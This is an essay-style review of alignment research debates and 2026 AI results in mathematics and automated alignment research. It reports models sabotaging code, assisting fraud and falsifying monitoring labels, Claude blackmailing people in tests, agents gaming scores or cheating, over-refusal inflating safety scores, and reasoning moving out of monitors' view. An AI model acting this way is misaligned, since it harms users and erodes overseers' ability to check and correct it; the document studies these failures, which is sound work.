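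New failures kept appearing after the work on advice and constitutions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

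This makes it unlikely that developers only need more of the same data. It doesn't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues found, mostly in experiments on older and smaller models, that some training generalises much better than other training. They also said that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, and they can't fully explain why their best methods work. For instance, they suspect that it helps if the AI in a story is psychologically healthy, but any stories about kind AI might be enough. Without an explanation, developers have to discover each method's limits through its failures.

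### Does alignment as a whole lack an idea?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* that people who have made a breakthrough can usually explain its central idea compellingly. Listeners should see that the idea would be a big insight if true, even if they don't believe it at once. His best examples are Einstein's ideas that time is relative and that gravity is equivalent to acceleration. He also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who distrusts any claimed proof that P and NP differ if it doesn't clearly explain how it gets past the obstacles that defeated earlier attempts.

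Ngo then goes through the main ideas behind existing alignment proposals and finds none strong enough for the hardest version of the problem. One idea is that breaking up a complex task makes it easier to supervise. Ngo replies that people already do this whenever they evaluate anything, so the insight would have to be about *how* to break it up. He doesn't believe at all in another idea, from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that an agent uncertain about human preferences will accept correction. When Ngo asked Christiano which part of the work on latent knowledge would match a machine's concepts to human ones, Christiano mainly answered that the matching might turn out to be easy.

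Ngo thinks ordinary trial and error is especially risky in alignment, because the same pressure that makes AI more capable also tends to make it misaligned. Without a strong insight, researchers are more likely to end up with a proposal whose flaw they can no longer see than with one that has no flaw. He allows that alignment may be more of an engineering problem, in which case careful work on existing methods could be enough.

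Ngo's own counterexamples weaken the case for his test. Physicists first saw quantisation, the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts, as a trick to make the equations work. Someone first hearing about Turing machines might reasonably have wondered whether the idea had any value. Ngo's test would have rejected or at least delayed both ideas. It can also pass wrong ideas, such as the luminiferous aether. Even a compelling insight doesn't always end the search. Diffie and Hellman's idea of a public key passes the test easily, but others still had to find a method.

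By contrast, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, had already argued in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) that most scientific progress comes from ideas that are partly wrong. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, at first predicted observations less well than the one it replaced. The mathematician Yutaka Taniyama helped formulate the conjecture behind the proof of Fermat's last theorem, and his friend Goro Shimura admired his gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Shimi wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal either, but he values the work on latent knowledge because it has pushed people to solve the problem or explain why they can't.

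Both writers cite Einstein in support of their views. Shimi points out that Einstein built on many failed attempts to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism. In a comment on Ngo's post, he adds that Ngo judges Einstein and Darwin by their mature theories but Turing by an early draft. Ngo answers that Einstein's and Darwin's insights also needed years of further work, and decades in Darwin's case. The two agree on a good deal, including Ngo's main point that people should stop presenting "this is the best direction I have" as "this could solve alignment". Ngo's test is more useful for judging a claimed solution, while Shimi's advice is more useful for deciding what to try next.

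Shimi's examples have two features that alignment research may lack. Astronomers could keep comparing Copernicus's model with the sky, and mathematicians could eventually check a proof, so people found out which mistakes were productive. The mistakes also put nobody in danger, whereas a laboratory's wrong safety assessment might. His advice therefore suits the first row of the table much less well than the lower rows, where a failed proposal uses up a few months of someone's time.

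In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth criticises most alignment researchers for their choice of problems. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Over time, he argues, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their work matters.

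Wentworth assumes that most of the field works this way, and his invented story of Alice and Bob explains the pattern but isn't evidence for it. He also grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. The history of debate doesn't fit Bob very well, since Brown-Cohen and his colleagues took on a serious known obstacle, obfuscated arguments. Interpretability fits better, because two leading teams have moved towards problems with quicker feedback. But Lindsey has a good reason for the move, since Anthropic needs these tools now, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

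Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says can often see how to approach the hard problems when others can't. Cocks's success at GCHQ gives this some support, but it doesn't show that physics is the right background for alignment.

Hubinger doubts that anyone knows yet how hard alignment is. He uses a scale from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or settling whether P equals NP. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, alignment is only as hard as the steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, but is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP.

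He argues that people have met only easy versions of the problem. When he wrote, they could still judge what a model had done by reading a record of it, and misaligned models tended to state their bad intentions openly. In early 2024 he had described three ways training might produce a misaligned model. He has since lowered his estimate of the chance that the first, training on text alone, would be catastrophic, from 5–10% to 1–5%. He gave the highest estimate, 20–25%, to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because an agent can do better at these by gaining money and influence. Developers had done little such training by late 2025. One of the easy conditions has already weakened. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

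Hubinger's three comparisons differ in kind as well as size. Steam engines and Apollo needed new science and many inventions, but much of the danger came from errors such as a faulty valve or bad wiring, and engineers could study the wreckage. Apollo differed from the steam engine mostly in having more parts that could fail. P versus NP is hard because nobody has found a proof, and careful work by many people might bring one no closer. Alignment could easily be like Apollo in the first few rows of the table and like P versus NP in one or two of the others, so giving it a single position on the scale would hide the differences among its problems.

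Some researchers expect ordinary iteration to be enough. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that people can learn from many failures, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will suddenly be able to take over. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Leike also says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, but he adds that they are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

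Recent experience supports this view. Researchers once feared that they would have to work out how to teach machines human values, but training on text turned out to provide most of the answer. When Claude blackmailed people in tests, Anthropic noticed, looked for the cause and found training that helped. Along the way, however, Sonnet 4.5 scored zero, which looked like success. Researchers found out otherwise because they could still look inside the model and compare it with better-behaved successors. Iteration will keep working as long as researchers have some such way to notice a failure before it does serious harm, and Garriga-Alonso's argument about smooth progress does not show that they will have one.

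## What mathematics and science show about AI

Mathematicians notice failures more reliably than almost anyone, because a computer can check every step of a proof. AI has also made its most surprising discoveries in mathematics. What these discoveries imply for alignment depends on who supplied the decisive idea in each case, how many attempts it took, and what checked the result.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

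On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how closely a standard formula can predict the number of primes below a given number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by at most about 1.1 million.

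*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on why people prized such problems. Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In other words, he saw finding one as a construction problem of the hardest kind.

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the task comes down to limiting how many points a certain curve can have. Roughly, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every one of those points, and zero several times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated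 ones repeatedly. If each of N points counts m times, then

N × m ≤ D

A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have tenfold zeros at no more than 100 points. Mathematicians use derivatives to check whether a zero is repeated, but whole numbers don't have derivatives, so nobody knew how to apply the method to the original problem.

Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in chains of "theta lifts", operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting into another. Each link in the chain partly substitutes for a repeated zero. Alpöge says he had the two of them trying to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and that he found the part of the real problem that resembled it. Claude then suggested a chain of √X links for a sum over prime powers up to X, which is 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians.

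A person chose the direction, and the model supplied at least one decisive step and much of the technical work. Alpöge writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. His own account is the only evidence for this division of labour, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he had more reason to exaggerate his own part than to play it down.

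The number of attempts is harder to establish. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with a Stepanov-style result that OpenAI had just announced, and ends on 16 November. Anthropic reports that an earlier request to Claude, in the summer, failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a new theorem about the zeta function. According to Anthropic's paper on the theorem, which lists Claude as its author, a staff member had posed the problem and guided that investigation.

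Almost nobody expected a proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected one around 2035, and Tao had speculated about 2050. Mowshowitz reports that Claude itself, when asked about a 40-day window, gave a probability of 0.05%. These errors are a reason for caution about claims that a missing alignment idea is far beyond AI, though claims that it is close are also guesses.

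### Seventeen million lines that nobody has read

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, not as a paper. Reading it all at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take eight years.

The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of formal mathematics.) They had to confirm four things:

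1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem at the end is that statement and not something similar. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the export.

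Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the files, so that malicious code hidden in them couldn't interfere. This is about as close as people have come to a checker that never accepts a false proof. It would work even if the proof's author were trying to deceive people, so nobody has to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

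Length hardly matters to such a checker, but it matters a great deal to human reviewers. Williams reports that mathematicians were still working through a rival draft of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. (By Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready.)

People still have to check the statement, because a computer can't check whether it matches what they meant, but this is much less work than checking the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) sets out the five theorems at the end of the proof and explains why they express the hypothesis and its generalisation. He also searched all 175,187 files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption, and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

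Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems. At about 76,000 lines, it is more than 200 times shorter than the original, but it is still code. As of late November, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis is true but had no complete explanation in words of why.

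The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Their argument has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, but the loss of insight is real and could be harmful in alignment. Suppose a laboratory had an unreadable but machine-checked proof that a training method produces honest models under certain assumptions. It could rely on the theorem wherever the assumptions held. But if one of them was false for its newest model, its researchers wouldn't know which parts of the proof still held or how to repair the rest.

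### An old tool in a new place

People did understand an earlier result, in which the model needed much less guidance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a question from 1946. Place n points on a flat surface. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In an ordinary square grid with unit spacing, each point has at most four such neighbours, so there are about 2n pairs. Paul Erdős showed that a better choice of grid gives about

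n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The exponent sinks slowly towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for any arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is fixed and greater than zero. For these, the exponent never sinks to 1.

The model produced the mathematics "in one shot", according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), in which a group of mathematicians simplify and somewhat generalize the proof. People then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition.

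Opinions differ on how original the proof was. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, denies that the model invented something fundamentally new. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who thinks the proof shows that models can have original and ingenious ideas. The two may not disagree much, since the proof used existing tools from algebraic number theory that nobody seems to have applied to this problem before. Clifford Cocks did something comparable when he applied number theory to encryption.

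A single successful attempt is weak evidence that the idea was easy for the model to find, because Erdős posed thousands of problems and the model's success rate depends on how many others it tried. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes a system of agents, built on a different company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system had a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution, so evidently more than one system could find the idea. However, the researchers chose a problem that they already knew AI could solve, so the run doesn't show how such a system would do on a typical open problem.

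Mathematicians checked the proof by reading it, and computers later checked most of it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes two older theorems, and people compared its statements of them with the original sources.

Because mathematicians understood the argument, they could also build on it. Quanta Magazine reports that they improved the result substantially within weeks. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that problem quite a bit, and said that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

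### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations also began with news that something might be possible. The equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a prize of $1 million. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open.

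The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. Nobody knew which were true, so OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents. It also gave agents easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that question in about 50 hours.

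This was valuable partial feedback. OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the easier problem. It also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. About 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had proved C and D. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly the length of a million books. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars.

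The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. C and D allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The hard part is making the fluid's speed grow without limit while keeping the force smooth, which requires enormous terms in the equations to cancel almost exactly.

The source of the decisive idea is uncertain. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing breakdowns with an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used language models to extend this approach, and by August they had a forced breakdown for fluids without viscosity. The rumour that reached OpenAI was about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that de-identified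 data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics.

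Buckmaster and Alpöge went further in November with a 79-page paper on the version without an outside force, which many mathematicians consider the real problem. Their argument depends on a large numerical calculation. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that they had not released the calculation by 21 November, so others couldn't yet rerun the most important step.

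### Searching with a score

In other cases people supplied the method and AI made the search bigger or better. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program. An evaluator written by people scores each new version, and the system keeps the best ones and changes them again. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and works for complex numbers.

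It also found a way to make 593 equal spheres touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Problems like this provide a lot of feedback on partial solutions. If the 593 spheres overlap slightly, a program can measure the overlap and look for changes that reduce it. Once the overlap is gone, an exact calculation confirms the result.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is similar. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

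y² = x³ − 2

One solution in fractions is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383. Drawing more lines of this kind can produce every fractional solution from the one starting point, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 needs 32 independent starting points. Finding such a curve is very hard, but a computer can confirm that the 32 points are independent once they are known.

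Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. It is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit, and a higher record doesn't settle that question.

| Result | Who supplied the decisive idea | Known effort | What checked it | Kind of discovery |
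|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied at least one decisive step | About six weeks, after an earlier failure | Several proof checkers | New combination, possibly with a new idea |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Uncertain | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Lean | New combination, found by a very large search |
| Unit distances | The model | One attempt, on one of many possible problems | Mathematicians, then Lean | New combination |
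| AlphaEvolve's constructions | The system, guided by scores that people defined | Many rounds of automatic trials | Exact calculation | Larger search |
| Elliptic-curve ranks | Elkies, in 2006 | Several months of searching | Exact calculation | Larger search |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the only candidate for an entirely new idea, and Williams thinks it is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains one. This is less of a limitation than it may seem, because RSA was also a new combination, and several of the missing constructions in alignment might combine things that somebody already knows.

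A more important limitation is that people had stated all five problems precisely before AI started working on them. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Navier–Stokes problem had an official wording with four labelled versions. No one had to decide what would count as a solution, whereas researchers on the shutdown problem still disagree about what would solve it.

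### AI as a checker

Conventional software did the final check on the results that went through Lean. AI's part in the checking was to translate arguments into a form the software could read. AI has become good at this, and a mistake in translating a step does little harm because the software rejects steps that don't follow. Mistranslating the theorem itself is dangerous, so people still compare the formal statement with the original by hand.

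Models are much less reliable when they judge an argument in ordinary language. In *Gödel Test* (2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five simple but unsolved conjectures about optimisation. It did well on three, and on one of these it refuted the conjecture and proved a different result. It failed on the harder problems, and some of its false proofs looked convincing until the researchers checked them closely.

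GPT-5 is an old model, and its successors make fewer mistakes. It is less clear whether they also detect more of the mistakes that remain. Rao and colleagues' AI judges missed many wrong solutions, and even the method that asked a model to name specific errors accepted 13 of 58 wrong Putnam proofs, which is far too many for a method meant to recognise a rare idea.

AI can also check work by redoing it. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right. Its score was lower at first because mistakes in the human solutions had led to several correct answers being marked wrong.

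Comparing two solvers' answers can find errors with little work, since people only have to recheck the problems on which the answers differ. But it can't find a mistake that both solvers made. In physics, a person and a model that make separate errors in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong formula. Two safety assessments can more easily agree on a wrong answer, because there are only a few possible verdicts.

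For theorems with an agreed formal statement, proof assistants have made checking clearly the stronger skill. The most thorough check of the shortened Riemann proof took Rubinstein's group five hours. For calculations with a definite answer, the best models find and check solutions about equally well, because they check by solving the problem again. For arguments in prose, models seem better at finding than at checking. They can produce a correct proof that experts missed, and can also accept a wrong one that experts would reject. Most alignment research, and certainly a safety assessment, consists of arguments in prose about experiments.

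### When the check takes place in a laboratory

Protein design shows what happens when checks are fairly reliable but slow. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins meant to attach to particular targets, which is how many drugs work. About 11% of the designs did so, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. If each design has an 11% chance and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 works is

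1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

This is an excellent rate for a search. AI has made working candidates much less rare, and a laboratory can tell which ones attach. But the laboratory has to make and measure each protein, so it can't test a million candidates overnight as a program can.

A protein that attaches to its target might still be toxic, or the body might break it down too fast, and researchers find this out by testing it in animals and patients over several years. If a project needs one month of design and nine months of testing, an AI that designs instantly shortens it from ten months to nine. The AI would save more time if its designs were good enough that fewer rounds of testing failed, and judging by the 11%, this may be the larger benefit.

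Empirical alignment research falls between these cases. Researchers can measure a model's sycophancy in hours, much faster than a biologist can test a drug. But the score is a proxy for how the model will behave in deployment, just as a drug's binding to its target is a proxy for whether it cures the disease. Deployment tests that behavior directly, as a clinical trial tests the cure.

### Two explanations of AI's strength in mathematics

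One explanation for why AI does so well in mathematics, based on Jason Wei's "verifier's law", is that developers can train it on millions of problems whose answers a program can check. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a similar view of the Riemann proof and, Mowshowitz reports, expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams considers this possible, but also thinks the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

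In September 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a different explanation, pretraining data. During pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. Mathematicians have written down centuries of definitions, theorems and worked proofs, so a model has a lot to learn from before anyone rewards it for a correct answer.

The discoveries give this explanation some support. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used algebraic number theory to answer a question about points on a plane, and Alpöge was struck by how much mathematics the Riemann proof draws on. A system that has read widely in every branch has an obvious advantage in finding such combinations. The experiments on reinforcement learning in small models also support the explanation, since that training mostly built on what the models could already do.

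On the other hand, most people who have read widely in mathematics can't write a long proof without a mistake, and models plausibly learn the necessary care from training with reliable rewards. Reading doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's discoveries either. Most of the changes its language models proposed were useless, and it made discoveries because an evaluator discarded the bad ones.

That example shows that a checker can provide rewards during training and, separately, pick out the good candidates afterwards. Pretraining data is an alternative to verification only as an explanation of where a model's ability comes from. Even if all of that ability came from human text, people would still need a checker to tell the model's one correct proof from a thousand convincing failures.

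Mathematics has both a huge literature and excellent checkers, so AI's success there can't show which matters more. Alignment theory could be a better test, because it has few publications but some of its problems have an exact statement or score. Examples are the Alignment Research Center's problem of estimating the average output of a random network and the search for a debate protocol with weaker assumptions. If verification matters most, AI should soon be strong on problems like these, and researchers could make progress simply by turning more of their questions into theorems and measurable tasks.

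If pretraining data matters most, an exact score will help less. The literature on debate or latent knowledge is much smaller than the literature on number theory. AI should then do well on alignment problems that resemble something in complexity theory or statistics, as the estimation problem partly does, and poorly on those that need concepts nobody has written about. It should also do better in philosophy than verifier's law suggests, since philosophers have written a great deal. But they argue persuasively for incompatible conclusions, and a model could learn to argue well for any of them.

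The hardest part of alignment theory includes defining corrigibility and what it means for a model to know something. Researchers have neither a reliable way to check such definitions nor many successful examples. On either explanation, AI should be weaker at this work than its record in mathematics suggests, and people will find it hard to tell when it has succeeded.

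## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

A program can already score attempts at a few alignment problems, and AI agents have worked on some of these problems with little human direction. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of this kind on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model supervises a larger one. This stands in for people supervising AI that knows more than they do.

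### Learning from a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The student had to learn from training examples labelled by the teacher, sometimes wrongly, without seeing the correct labels. The student might copy the teacher's mistakes. But it may already have learned a good deal about what makes a reply good, and then even unreliable labels could be enough to bring that knowledge out.

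The researchers measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 64.6% with the teacher's labels has recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

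The accuracies in this example are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are the study's main results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents proposed their own ideas, trained models, submitted predictions for scoring, and shared findings and code. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

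The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They were free to invent methods, while the two researchers only tuned known ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and used the test scores to guide their search, so their final score is probably a little too high. Some agents found ways to score well without using the teacher. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right. The researchers disqualified such entries, but none had predicted these tricks.

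### What the agents came up with

One of the discovered methods, which recovered 0.78 of the gap, estimates how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. It works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six readings of which way the student leans and how strongly.
2. For each pair of replies, record how confident the teacher was, how the student leaned on average, how much that varied between readings, and whether the two models agreed.
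3. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong about pairs like this one, by finding the error rates that best explain all the labels it gave.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's leaning into a probability that the first reply is better.
5. Train the student on these probabilities, use its new judgements to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and recalculate. Do this twice.

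Suppose the student gives reply A a 20% chance of being better, but the teacher chose A. An unsure teacher might choose A 60% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't, so its choice raises the probability only to 27%. If the teacher was confident and those rates were 95% and 5%, the probability would rise to 83%.

Statisticians have long used similar techniques to deal with unreliable labels, so this is a new combination of familiar parts. An even simpler method trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It recovered 0.68 of the gap, about three times the 0.23 recovered by the researchers' best attempt. If such a simple method does so well, working methods can't have been very rare, and 0.23 was a weak baseline.

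Wen and colleagues call some of the ideas "alien". Their example is a method that keeps the half of the data whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of which data points are similar. They could still understand all the methods, and they report that understanding and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Christiano's claim that checking research is easier than producing it, at least for a problem that comes with a score.

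### Away from the original data

The researchers then applied two of the methods to new tasks, changing only their settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking mathematics answers and 0.47 in checking code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

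A trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers used the method described step by step above to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which replies are helpful. The model's score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's shorter account describes this as a trial of the most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the one that had recovered 0.78.)

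The method needs the untrained model to lean clearly one way or the other, and on this data the model hardly leaned either way. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the leanings badly, because they only let the model answer with a single letter and no reasoning. One failed trial doesn't show that the agents' methods are useless for large models. But the near-perfect score comes from one pair of small models, so there is no evidence yet that a laboratory would get a similar benefit.

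### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, lying under pressure, revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days trying to improve an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

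A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed, and then it took the geometric mean of these percentages. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 34%, although the ordinary average is 47%. Agents had to improve the result on every benchmark to score above zero.

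The highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all versions of an audit in which another AI system made up new scenarios. These are the study's most convincing results, because the agents could not tune their methods to the tests.

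By contrast, when a team worked on just one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark, which the team hadn't seen, and widened the gap by 12% on a third, also unseen.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one from the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner was therefore not measurably safer than the method from the middle. They ran these audits for only two failures, with four methods each, and treat whether higher benchmark scores mean safer models as an open question.

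The winning methods also made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, but with their sample sizes, only a loss of more than about 11 to 13 points counted as clear. They also excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 methods because the agents had cheated, though none of these was a winner.

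In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring version got 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 21.6. Refusing more is an easy way for a model to look safe, and the researchers had added a check for it before the agents started. Without that check, they would have chosen the higher-scoring but less useful version.

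They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in the audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Of the experiments in the two studies, this one comes closest to an AI system aligning its successor, although the two models were about equally capable. The audit also covered only the ten failures that the training aimed to fix.

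### Thirty human ideas

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas about the same failures. Each had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had published on a failure from the list. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

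Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers got one attempt and couldn't see how their ideas performed, whereas the agents could correct their mistakes after every result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without clearly damaging the model's other abilities. The researchers might have fixed the problem with another attempt.

The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high by luck. Selecting the highest score exaggerates the agents' lead over the humans, but it doesn't affect the tests on unseen benchmarks.

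For deception, people and agents arrived at much the same idea. A small model may correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but switch to Sydney when a user insists on it. The best human idea and the agents' best method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. Earlier papers had proposed this approach. The human version concentrates on the prompts where pressure changes the model's answer.

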